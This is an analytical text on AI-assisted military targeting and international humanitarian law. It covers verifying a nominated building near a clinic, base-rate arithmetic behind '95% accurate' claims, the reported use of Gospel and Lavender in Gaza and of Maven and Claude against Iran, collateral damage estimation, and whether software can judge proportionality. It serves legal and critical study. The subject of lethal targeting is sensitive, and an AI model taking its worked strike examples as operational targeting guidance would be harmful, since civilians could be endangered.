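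She then tests whether the lorries mattered to the conclusion. She deletes the note about them and runs the same request several times, since the wording changes between runs. If the model still finds the strike lawful, its conclusion did not depend on the lorry traffic. She also asks for a paragraph opposing the strike on the same facts. If that paragraph is just as confident, her request to support the strike probably influenced the first draft more than the evidence did.

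The sentence about electricity presents an open question as settled. The ICRC holds that foreseeable indirect harm counts in the proportionality assessment. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual excludes harm that is too remote, and nobody has drawn a precise line between harm that counts and harm that is too remote. The adviser finds the problem by asking which authority supports the phrase "legally irrelevant" and checking her own government's position. She should tell the commander that the point is disputed and find out whether the clinic has a generator.

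The last fault is the hardest to see because it is an omission. The paragraph doesn't mention another drone pass, a smaller weapon or a different time for the strike, and it calls the strike lawful without weighing the expected harm to patients. She will notice this only if she compares the draft with a list of questions she wrote beforehand. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly advise planners to think about a problem before putting it to a model.

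She replaces the draft with her own version:

> The available information does not yet establish that the building is a military objective. The system's label and the lorry traffic justify further checks, but the lorries may also be supplying the clinic. The clinic keeps its special protection. Before any strike, the staff should fly another drone pass and ask the intelligence section whether any intercept concerns this building. If those checks confirm that the building is a weapons store, I will advise on timing, choice of weapon and expected harm to patients, including harm from a loss of power.

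## Checking a target that a system has nominated

The legal adviser wants another drone pass and a search of the intercepts before any strike on the building near the clinic, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those planning an attack to do everything "feasible" to verify the target, including checking that it has no special protection. Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, allowing for both humanitarian and military considerations.

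Most of the legal questions about a target concern something other than the resemblance that a score measures.

| Legal question | What a classification score can contribute | What the staff still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right building or person? | Little | Whether the address, coordinates or phone still belong to the target |
| What is the building's use today? | Evidence, as of the date of the images | Whether the use has changed since |
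| Does that use help the enemy's military action, and would destroying the building bring a definite military advantage now? | Almost nothing | What the enemy keeps there, and how its loss would serve the commander's objectives |
| Is the person a combatant, a fighter in an armed group, or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities? | Evidence of links to known fighters | What the person actually does |
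| Has the person surrendered, or is he too badly wounded to fight? | Nothing, unless the system looks for it at that moment | What someone can see just before the attack |
| Does the building or person have special protection? | Nothing, unless the system searches for protected sites and people | Medical or other protected status, and whether any misuse has ended it |

States disagree about who counts as a member of an armed group. The ICRC's 2009 guidance limits membership to people with a continuous combat function, while the United States also accepts formal membership. A group's enlisted cook would therefore be a civilian under the ICRC's definition but a lawful target under the US one. A force that applies one definition will get misleading scores from a model trained on the other.

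### When doubt remains

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) has a narrower rule for objects. If an attacker doubts whether something normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. The presumption applies to the building near the clinic if it is a house or a shop, but not if the enemy's army built it as a depot. Even then, the staff must verify what it is now.

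Governments differ over how much doubt triggers these rules. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that Article 50 applies only to substantial doubt that remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops. France made a similar declaration. Israel is not a party, but the ICRC's study of customary law records Israel's view that the commander's doubt about an object must be significant, and that a slight possibility of being mistaken is not enough.

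The United States long denied that Article 52(3) reflected customary law. Under its law of war manual, revised in 2023, commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This brings the American position closer to the Protocol, but how strong the information must be is still open to argument.

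An adviser applying any of these texts can't judge whether doubt is slight or substantial without a rough idea of how likely the staff is to be wrong.

### What "95 per cent accurate" tells the commander

Suppose the software detects 90 per cent of weapons stores and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other buildings, as in the comparison of a town with a depot. It now searches a district of 10,000 buildings, 200 of which are weapons stores.

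| | Weapons stores | Other buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The share of flagged buildings that really are weapons stores is

180 ÷ (180 + 490) = 180 ÷ 670 ≈ 0.27

or 27 per cent. Nearly three in four flagged buildings are something else.

Someone then summarises the result on a slide as "95% accurate", because the software labelled 9,490 of the 10,000 buildings correctly (180 weapons stores and 9,310 other buildings). The figure is true, but the commander will almost certainly take it to mean that 95 of every 100 buildings on his target list are weapons stores. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when targets are rare. A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate in this district, because 9,800 of the buildings are not stores.

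An accurate slide would read "in this district, about 27 in 100 flagged buildings are weapons stores". That figure is an average, and the proportion may be higher among buildings with the highest scores, if somebody has tested what the scores mean. It will be lower among buildings whose resemblance to a store can have an innocent explanation. For example, if the software wrongly flags 20 per cent of harmless buildings that receive lorries at night, and stores are no more common among buildings with night deliveries than elsewhere, only about 8 per cent of its flags on those buildings are right.

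Independent evidence can change these figures a great deal. The calculation uses odds:

odds after the new evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing it at a store ÷ chance of seeing it elsewhere)

Of the 670 flagged buildings, 180 are stores and 490 are not, so a flag alone gives a 27 per cent chance that a building is a store. Suppose a low drone pass shows rocket crates at 80 per cent of the stores and appears to show them at 10 per cent of the other buildings. Then 144 stores and 49 other buildings would pass the check, and a building that passes would have about a 75 per cent chance of being a store. If a second source of the same quality also confirms it, the probability rises to about 96 per cent. If the drone pass finds no crates, the probability falls from 27 to about 8 per cent.

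All this assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose the second source is another program analysing the same video, and the same lorries lead it to wrongly confirm 60 per cent of the harmless buildings on the list. The probability that a confirmed building is a weapons store then rises only from 27 to 33 per cent. If clinics' storerooms receive as many lorries as weapons stores do, the traffic does not change the odds at all. The software has probably counted the lorries already, so an intelligence officer who cites them in support of its label counts them twice.

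A staff that has two days and an available drone but strikes on a 27 per cent chance has plainly not done everything feasible to verify its target, even though the law does not require a 96 per cent chance.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used two systems in Gaza that raise these questions on a large scale. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, flags buildings and other objects, and Lavender flags people. +972 Magazine reported on Gospel in November 2023 and, with its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, published an investigation of Lavender in April 2024.

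+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved with AI target generation. Yuval Abraham, the journalist who wrote it, told GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that some of his sources are whistleblowers, while others speak openly because they think the military's actions are justified. Agreement between people with such different motives makes invention less likely. But Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared the accounts with the *Guardian*, so the two outlets' stories rest partly on the same evidence.

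The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the main claims. Their published account of the two tools (IDF, 2024, last updated in October 2026) describes both as aids for human analysts. The table compares the two accounts of Lavender.

| | Officers quoted by +972 | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant; at its peak it marked 37,000 people | Organises existing intelligence in a database, which is not a list of people eligible for attack |
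| What the analyst checks | For junior suspects in the early weeks, only that the target was male | The basis of the identification, independently; an authorised officer must then approve the target |
| Time for each target | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | No figure |
| Errors | About 10 per cent | No figure; the IDF maintains that the tools reduce errors |
| What follows | Permission to bomb, subject to a look at collateral damage | An individual assessment of each strike and a commander's decision, which takes legal considerations into account |

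The two sides agree that both tools exist, and mostly dispute what people did with a suggestion once they had it. The IDF confirms that analysts use the tools when identifying targets. It first used Habsora in an operation in 2021, and accepts that the system suggests objects that are more likely to have a military connection. It says that an analyst must examine the sources behind a suggestion, and that the suggestion alone can never establish a target. The Conversation, however, relays +972's claim that Habsora generates targets "almost automatically".

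In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Yet +972 obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that compares people with known militants, ranks the results and applies a threshold. He was talking about the 2021 fighting and may have meant a different system. He also stressed that people make the final decision.

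#### What the 90 per cent measured

According to +972's sources, the army approved wide use of Lavender's output about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. The staff judged that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. This kind of figure is more useful than the one on the commander's slide because it is the share of flags that were right, so it already accounts for the fact that most people in Gaza are not militants.

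However, the figure does not measure whether a person is a lawful target. Hamas has run a government as well as an armed wing, so a police officer or civil defence worker may be affiliated with it without being a fighter. One officer told +972 that the developers had included employees of the Internal Security Ministry in the training data. If so, a "correct" match could still be a civilian. +972 treats the remaining 10 per cent as people outside Hamas's military wing, but that is a different measure and does not follow from the figure for affiliation with Hamas.

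The sample also measures the error rate only for the threshold in use on the day it was taken. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that when targets ran short "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a lower threshold added police and civil defence personnel to the targets. The error rate would then be higher than in the sample, perhaps much higher. If 10 per cent of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700, but nobody outside the military can tell how many of them the IDF attacked.

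The figure of 20 seconds also comes from B. and describes his own practice at one stage of the war. Kahn and colleagues doubt such reports, but if B. is right, his check achieved little. If 90 of 100 marked people are correctly identified and two of the ten mistakes are women, removing those two raises the share of correct identifications from 90 to about 92 per cent. Hearing a man's voice on the phone would not reveal that a militant had given the phone to his brother, which B. described as a common error.

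#### How much later checks can repair

The strongest answer to these criticisms is that people review a target after the software nominates it. In Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan call the use of such tools "a very preliminary" part of targeting. Defenders of the Israeli process add that legal advisers review targets at later stages. In its own account, the IDF lists legal considerations among the things a commander weighs but does not say who advises on them.

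Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reported Israeli practice that these systems do more than assist: they shape how targets are identified, selected and nominated, and may exclude people from legally significant decisions. Dorsey and Bo have the better argument, because a later reviewer can stop a bad nomination only if the file contains something that shows it is bad. If the file holds only the evidence that produced the flag, a conscientious lawyer could still approve an attack on the wrong person.

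Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in operation. The Jerusalem Post reported that the IDF told the *Washington Post* the tools had if anything reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate. The IDF has not published figures that would let outsiders test this, and its critics can't see the strike files. The written rules look sound, but it is still unclear whether analysts followed them in the first weeks of the war.

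### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

Less is publicly known about the American side. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged that the US military had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. He promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, as TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* reports. His predecessor, General Michael Kurilla, said that the command had built a system for striking more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that Cooper was using it against Iran. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

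The details of what the software did come mostly from unnamed sources. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report in which two sources said that the Maven Smart System, working with Anthropic's Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets before the war, with exact coordinates and a ranking by importance. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. Lyngaas's CNN article, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites several sources of its own, who said that tools such as Claude had flagged potential targets. The two sets of sources may overlap. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official claimed in June that the military had also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI.

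The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a *Guardian* report that Palantir's system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. That evaluation could be anything from a check against the no-strike list to a draft opinion on proportionality. A legal adviser who receives such a result should ask which rules the system applied, which facts it had, and whether anyone else on the staff has mistaken its answer for her legal advice.

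Nobody has published an error rate for the Iran campaign or a first-hand account of how long reviewers spent on a target. The figure of about 86 seconds per targeting decision in a War on the Rocks commentary is the average interval between strikes, 24 hours divided by 1,000. Reviews could have taken longer, because many people can review targets at once and, if the *Post*'s sources are right, the staff had prepared hundreds of targets in advance. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time available for review was exceedingly small and that mistakes would follow. His claim is plausible, but he was not describing files he had seen. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. The Pentagon has yet to release its findings on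 the strike that hit a school in Minab on the first day.

A person can decide to strike based only on a system's list of targets, so Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's assurance to the Senate that "humans make decisions" establishes who decides but not on what basis. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. To answer that, they would need to know how often the system had been right about similar targets and what other information the commander had.

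As forces strike more of the real targets in a long war, those that remain are rarer and the software's flags become less reliable, a problem that better software won't remove. According to O'Connor, Axios reported that Cooper had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. In the district of 10,000 buildings, suppose the division destroys 150 of the 200 weapons stores and searches the remaining buildings again. With the same error rates, the software flags 45 real stores and the same 490 harmless buildings, so only 8 per cent of its flags are right. There is no public evidence that American staffs lowered their standards as targets ran out, but a staff that kept the same standard would still make more mistakes.

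### Sources, contrary evidence and separate confirmation

The simplest safeguard is to show the reviewer the material behind a nomination, such as the image and its date, the intercept, and the name of whoever first reported the store. The reviewer can then see whether two items came from one drone, or whether the newest photograph is three months old. The IDF's rules already depend on this, because an analyst can't examine the basis of a suggestion without seeing it. The experiments on explanations only partly support this safeguard, because added detail can reassure users without improving their decisions.

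For that reason, the screen should also show evidence against the label. For the building near the clinic, this might include delivery records, the lack of guards, and nights when no lorry came. The commentary in War on the Rocks goes further and proposes a second AI system that challenges every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, but it reports no test of the idea. The idea is attractive, but a challenger built on the same model and data would probably miss what the first system missed. A fair test would count both the false targets that users reject and the real ones they wrongly reject.

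Separate confirmation has the best support, because the case for it rests on arithmetic. But its supporters should admit that it also leaves some flagged stores standing, which is a military drawback when rockets threaten a river crossing. The drone pass in the example finds crates at only 144 of the 180 flagged stores, and a second check of the same quality leaves about 115. A commander who insists on both checks will strike very few harmless buildings, but will leave more than a third of the flagged stores standing, at least until someone looks again.

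A rule that requires only "a second source" is easy to satisfy without a real check. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said in 2024 that humans had double-checked Maven's recommendations when the system helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. It is unclear from this statement whether they examined any new evidence. A useful second check draws on information the software did not have, comes from someone who has not seen the score, and could have contradicted the nomination. The drone pass qualifies if its operator's orders are to report what is at the building rather than to confirm a weapons store.

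### Software that looks for protected people and objects

Most targeting software searches for things to attack, but the same techniques can search for things that nobody may attack. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them. One exception is Maven, whose map can mark potential targets in yellow boxes and no-strike zones in blue ones, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, although the blue boxes can be wrong if the information behind them is out of date.

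Athena AI, an Australian system from a company of the same name, is a more ambitious attempt. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes software that identifies non-combatants, protected symbols, signs of surrender and signs of injury, and alerts an operator that he may not target the person or object. It also shows the probability of blast damage and the model's confidence in its labels. The developers began with difficult scenarios written by a former military lawyer, held workshops with lawyers and ethicists, and produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which they review every six months. They can trace each neural network to its training data and test results.

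This is a careful design process, but the article gives no results, such as how often Athena AI recognises a raised hand or a red cross, how often it raises a false alarm, or whether operators make better decisions with it than without it. The company's Stephen Bornstein is a co-author, and the article describes independent testing as work in progress. The Australian cadets' indifference to on-screen labels gives little reason to assume that an alert will stop an attack.

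Software that looks for protected people and buildings fails more dangerously than software that looks for targets. A reviewer can question a building that targeting software has wrongly flagged, but when protective software misses a clinic, nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to check. The software can't rely on emblems, because civilians wear none and many protected buildings carry none. The legal adviser should therefore treat an alert as a reason to stop and investigate, but should not treat the absence of one as evidence that nothing protected is there until tests show how much the system misses.

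At the division, Athena AI might recognise a red cross on the clinic's roof and mark the clinic as protected. It would provide no information about the two-storey building 60 metres away if that building had no emblem and nobody was standing outside. The staff would still have to find out what the lorries were carrying.

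## Using machine estimates of civilian harm

Suppose the drone pass finds rocket crates and an intercept mentions the building, so the division's legal adviser accepts that it is a weapons store. She still has to advise on the risk to the patients 60 metres away. She needs to know roughly how many people a strike would kill or injure, and staffs usually get that figure from a collateral damage estimate.

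### How an estimate is made

The best-documented method, set out in the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), has five levels of analysis. Analysts make an initial check at level 1, consider guided weapons in general at level 2 and particular weapons at level 3, and refine the plan at level 4. They estimate casualties only at level 5, which they reach when the earlier levels leave civilians in danger.

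Much of the work before level 5 is about distance. For each weapon, a table gives a *collateral effects radius*, roughly the distance within which the weapon endangers people and buildings. Suppose a large bomb has a radius of 80 metres (an invented figure) and the clinic is inside it. If a smaller bomb with a radius of 40 metres would be enough, the clinic is no longer in range and the analyst may not need to estimate casualties.

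Suppose only the larger bomb would destroy the store. At level 5 the analyst combines the size of the affected area, a figure from a population density table, and a casualty factor for the type of weapon. In simplified form:

estimated casualties = affected area × people per square metre × casualty factor

If 1,500 square metres of the clinic are within the radius, the table gives 0.02 people per square metre, and the factor is 0.1, the estimate is

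1,500 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 3

The density figure is an average, so it would be the same on a quiet afternoon and on the day of a vaccination campaign. AI could improve on it by counting people in drone video or by simulating the strike thousands of times. The older method remains in use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus for August 2026 lists the casualty worksheet and the radius tables.

US policy requires the combatant commands to use this method when they evaluate proportionality, but international humanitarian law doesn't require any particular estimate. French joint doctrine (CICDE, 2014) calls the estimate a "decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework", which helps the decision-maker weigh the risk against the expected military advantage.

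An estimate of civilian deaths contains no information about military advantage, so it can't show on its own whether the harm would be excessive. Three deaths could well be excessive if the strike destroys one parked lorry, but not if it stops rockets from hitting a crossing full of soldiers.

An estimate of deaths covers only part of the harm, because Additional Protocol I also counts injuries to civilians and damage to civilian objects. Estimation models often leave out secondary explosions, which occur when the strike sets off something at the target, and later effects such as a clinic losing electricity.

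The figure also depends on the staff having identified the target correctly. The 2015 revision of the American method clarified that identifying the target is not primarily the job of the analyst who prepares the estimate, so an analyst could carefully prepare an estimate for the wrong building. If the store were really the clinic's storeroom, the people working inside would be civilians, but an estimate that treated them as enemy fighters would count none of them.

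### What the figure of 3 hides

The division's software simulates the proposed strike at 8 p.m., during the clinic's evening session. These are the invented results.

| What happens | Chance | Civilian deaths | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic escapes serious damage | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Fragments hit the waiting room | 15% | 5 | 0.75 |
| The rockets explode and the clinic collapses | 5% | 45 | 2.25 |
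| Mean | | | 3.0 |

The target screen shows only "3", the mean number of civilian deaths in the simulation. No simulated outcome has three deaths. The strike will probably kill no civilians, but it has a one in 20 chance of killing 45, which accounts for three-quarters of the mean.

Another strike that was certain to kill three people would produce the same display. The Protocol's phrase "may be expected" doesn't require commanders to use an average, and it is debatable how much weight they should give a small chance of disaster. A commander can't weigh that chance if he doesn't know it exists. If he approves 20 strikes with the same 5 per cent risk, the probability that at least one kills 45 civilians is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

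Now suppose the software ignores secondary explosions and counts the third outcome as harmless. The mean falls to 0.75, and the screen shows "1". The strike is valuable because the building is full of rockets, but those rockets could also bring down the clinic. The staff's case would be inconsistent if it counted destroying the rockets as a military advantage but left the effects of their explosion out of the expected harm.

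The division also has a standing rule that any strike expected to kill more than five civilians needs approval from corps headquarters. Since the estimate of three is below five, somebody writes "within limits" on the slide, and by the time the slide reaches the commander the phrase has become "proportionate". But the limit does not depend on what the strike would achieve. A strike expected to kill four civilians would not need corps approval even if the target were one sentry, while a strike expected to kill eight would need it even if the strike were lawful. The average also doesn't show that one strike in 20 would kill 45 people, nine times the limit.

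The clinic closes at 10 p.m., which nobody has yet mentioned. A strike after that would reduce the mean to 0.5 deaths, but the software scored only the strike that the operations officer proposed. If waiting two hours is feasible, a strike at 8 p.m. would breach the duty to take precautions even if three deaths would not be excessive.

During a delay, the enemy could move the rockets or fire them at 9 p.m. The operations officer may have a good reason to strike at 8 p.m., but he should have to state it. The adviser can't learn from the figure of 3 that there was another option.

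### Whether software can judge proportionality

A developer could go further and have the software label a strike "proportionate" or "disproportionate". The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, whose work informs Dorsey's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), argues that such a system would be unfit for the task even if someone could build it, because its output would come from a different kind of reasoning than the law requires.

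She argues that a commander has to judge a particular strike in the context of its campaign and objectives, whereas a machine-learning system measures how closely the case matches patterns in its training data. Those patterns may include legally irrelevant factors. More data wouldn't necessarily help, because the commander's judgement also depends on the background of the conflict and the institution fighting it.

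Woodcock points out that civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. A commander weighs them by qualitative judgement, and the standard of the reasonable commander is based on the experience and training that military professionals share. She doesn't think statistics can reproduce that judgement.

Finally, the judgement involves placing a value on human life. People can do this because they are mortal and can suffer, whereas a model can only imitate the judgements people have made.

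The point about the value of life is the hardest to test. It supports leaving the decision to a person who can be held accountable for it, but it doesn't show that a recommendation would be useless to that person. The comparison with training data applies to people to some extent, since officers also learn from past cases.

The argument is stronger on the practical problem of training a system to judge proportionality. To train a system to recognise weapons stores, developers can in principle send someone to look inside the buildings, but they have no equivalent way to find out whether a past attack was proportionate. They would have to rely on the opinions of officers or lawyers, so the system would predict what those people would probably have said.

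Woodcock accepts that commanders can use systems that only supply information, but warns that the way these systems select and present it can shape the legal judgement. A system may be unreliable in conditions that its training data did not cover, or reproduce old biases about who looks dangerous. Because the system is opaque, the commander may also be unable to decide how much weight to give its output. She thinks commanders need at least a basic understanding of the system, an explanation of the particular output, and a justification of how they used it.

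A count of civilians illustrates the problem. Suppose ten people are standing near a target, and the software gives each a 60 per cent chance of being a civilian. It could show the commander any of three figures:

- 0, if it counts only people who are at least 70 per cent likely to be civilians;
- 6, if it adds up the probabilities;
- 10, if it treats everyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian.

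The last figure is closest to the rule on doubt in Article 50. The developer's choice of method could therefore remove ten people from the proportionality judgement before the commander begins it. Davidovic (2025), in *AI and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, adds a practical reason to ask why the software rates someone as 60 per cent likely to be a civilian. The answer may help an officer find a way to reduce the risk to that person.

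The case for using machine estimates as a source of information is still fairly strong, provided that the numbers are roughly right and the commander can see what they cover. A person guessing from a photograph may overlook families in a basement whom a population table would include. Dorsey accepts that these tools can sometimes help to protect civilians.

### How much human experts disagree

If human judgement were consistent, it would be easy to prefer it to a machine's recommendation. *Unreliable Protection* (2020), an experiment by Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, suggests that it isn't. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the research centre where Sulitzeanu-Kenan works, the participants were:

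- 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in law or in the philosophy of morality and war;
- 234 military officers from the United States and Israel;
- 960 US citizens.

The experts read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much collateral damage would be legitimate. The researchers then tested whether the experts gave similar answers, whether the answers changed in response to factors that ought to matter, and how much biases affected the answers.

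The academics and officers did well on the second test, unlike the ordinary citizens. But Statman and colleagues found that neither expert group converged to a reasonable degree. They concluded that the proportionality rule may not protect civilians reliably even when the warring parties try to follow it. Nationality also seems to have mattered, since the Israeli officers were less tolerant of higher civilian casualties than the Americans were, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDI study reveals*.

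*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* reports a similar result from another experiment, in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged targeted killings of suspected terrorists. Their judgements responded to legally relevant facts but also correlated strongly with their ideological preferences.

These were surveys, and commanders don't normally decide alone. Staff, legal advisers and the rules of engagement might bring different commanders' judgments closer together, though everyone might equally follow the first number they see. Experts can also disagree about hard cases while agreeing about extreme ones. In its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court thought it proportionate to shoot a sniper on his porch even if a passer-by is harmed, but not to bomb the building from the air and harm scores of people. The court accepted that striking the balance is difficult and has to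 proceed case by case, as quoted in the legal magazine JUSTICE.

The results do weaken Woodcock's appeal to commanders' common experience. If their training gave them a shared sense of what is reasonable, officers should have given more similar answers. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes using virtue ethics, which bases decisions on how a person of good character would act. That may be sensible for training officers, but the division's commander couldn't use it to decide whether to accept a one in 20 chance of 45 deaths.

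The developers of a recommendation system would have to train it on the judgements of people who disagree. They could average the answers or choose one group's, and a system trained on American officers' judgements might approve strikes that one trained on Israeli officers' judgements would reject. Supporters might value such a system for giving the same answer every time, but its display would hide a disagreement that the commander ought to hear about.

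The experiment gives more support to systems that provide information. Experts responded to relevant facts, so better information should improve their judgements even if they still disagree about where the limit is.

### Dorsey's argument about numbers and precautions

Dorsey also sees a problem even when the estimates are accurate. She argues that AI continues a long military habit of turning legal and moral judgements into numbers, and that the numbers gradually replace the judgements. In law, precautions come before proportionality, but staff who start with a casualty figure tend to ask whether it is acceptable before asking how to avoid the deaths.

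The mechanism Dorsey describes is *anchoring*, in which the first number people see influences their later judgement even after new information arrives. If planners give the commander an estimate of 3 and a later report says the clinic is unusually busy, he may raise the estimate only to 4 when the new evidence would justify 10. Dorsey adds that officers who repeatedly accept such figures may lose the skill to judge for themselves.

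In a longer version of the argument, she traces this habit to the Vietnam War. The American military's Hamlet Evaluation System turned reports on enemy presence and government control in villages into measures of progress. The results looked precise, but they misrepresented conditions in the villages because the reports were subjective and sometimes manipulated. In the campaigns after 2001, US forces used programs to estimate civilian harm, including one nicknamed "Bugsplat". In some drone strikes, they targeted people for their patterns of behaviour without establishing who those people were.

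Armed forces have often trusted poor numbers, but this history doesn't show that the numbers caused them to neglect precautions, because no comparable staff did the same work without numbers. The American method gives some reason to doubt that link. At Levels 2 to 4, analysts consider different weapons and ways of using them before anyone counts casualties, so a numerical method can prompt precautions if its designers build them in. Such a method is less likely to prompt staff to wait until the clinic closes or to leave the building alone, so Dorsey's concern seems well founded for those choices.

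### Numerical casualty limits

Dorsey's main example is the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, the number of civilian deaths that a commander may accept in a strike without asking for higher approval. As Dorsey describes it, a strike expected to kill fewer civilians than this may also go ahead without further steps to ensure that it is legal.

US forces have used widely varying limits on expected civilian deaths to determine who must approve a strike. The reported limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero in other operations. These limits don't determine whether a strike is lawful, so a strike expected to kill 29 civilians can be unlawful under a limit of 30, and one expected to kill a single civilian can be lawful under a limit of zero. But a busy staff may start to treat any strike below the limit as lawful, and a high limit can make deaths below it seem routine.

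The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, which some people who work to protect civilians regretted. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a number "you don't have the forcing mechanism" for a conversation about what harm is acceptable. She has a point, because a limit of zero sends every strike with an expected civilian death to a more senior officer, who may have more time and better advice. Removing the number doesn't ensure anyone will think harder, and commanders may apply private limits that nobody can review.

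The reports from Gaza show what can happen when a limit is high and other checks are weak. Dorsey quotes a +972 Magazine source who said that the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two without special permission, even if 20 civilians died as collateral damage. The source added that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". Dorsey also cites a December 2024 New York Times investigation, which reported that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters. The IDF maintains that it assesses each strike individually.

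If the source described the practice correctly, the army treated a limit that determined who had to approve a strike as if it determined whether the strike was lawful. The advantage of killing a junior fighter depends on what he does, since he might be a cook or a rocket engineer, and it is hard to see how killing one could justify 20 civilian deaths as a general rule. An individual assessment could correct this, but only if someone compared the expected civilian deaths with the value of that particular target. The outside evidence doesn't establish how often that happened.

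### Writing the legal tests as rules

Other researchers have tried to build the legal tests into software explicitly. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose a system that uses machine learning to predict the results of each possible attack and score its military advantage and incidental harm. Written rules then apply the legal tests to these scores. The system is designed for a fully autonomous weapon, but the researchers suggest that a decision aid could use parts of it.

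Writing *H* for expected incidental harm and *A* for expected military advantage, the main tests are:

| Legal duty | Rule in the proposed system |
|---|---|
| Choose the target that endangers civilians least, if the advantage is similar (Article 57(3)) | If *A* is about equal for two targets, choose the one with the lower *H* |
| Do not attack if the harm would be excessive | The attack is lawful only if *H* ÷ *A* is no greater than a threshold *p* |
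| Minimise civilian harm | Choose the option with the lowest *H* ÷ *A* |

Suppose the strike at 8 p.m. has an advantage of 6 on some scale, and waiting reduces this to 5 because the enemy might move a few rockets. The scores are 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 for the 8 p.m. strike and 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 for the strike after the clinic closes. The third rule selects the later strike, which the staff had overlooked. A system that had to compare several times and weapons in this way would be better than one that scored a single proposal. But it can compare only the options it generates, and it won't include waiting unless someone programs it to consider the clinic's opening hours.

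The ratio can also give a doubtful answer. Suppose one strike has an advantage of 10 and an expected harm of 4, while a smaller strike has an advantage of 4 and an expected harm of 2. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.5, so the rule selects the larger strike, which has twice as many expected deaths. The law might allow that choice if the smaller strike gave up too much advantage, and Kwik and colleagues recognise that commanders may reject a precaution for this reason. But someone should have to argue that the loss would be too great, and the formula selects the larger strike without that argument.

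The system also uses expected values, so a strike certain to kill three people and a strike with a 5 per cent chance of killing 45 could both pass or both fail. Its designers don't say what *p* should be, and no treaty sets a number. They propose to have people label possible results, then train a model on those labels to score advantage and harm. The experiment by Statman and colleagues gives good reason to expect those people to disagree.

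Kwik and colleagues claim that explicit rules make the system more transparent, which is partly true. A reviewer could see that the software divided 3 by 6 and compared the result with *p*, but might still not know where the 6 came from, and the legal result depends on that number. The proposal is a position paper without a working system or test results, and it leaves the technical checking to later work.

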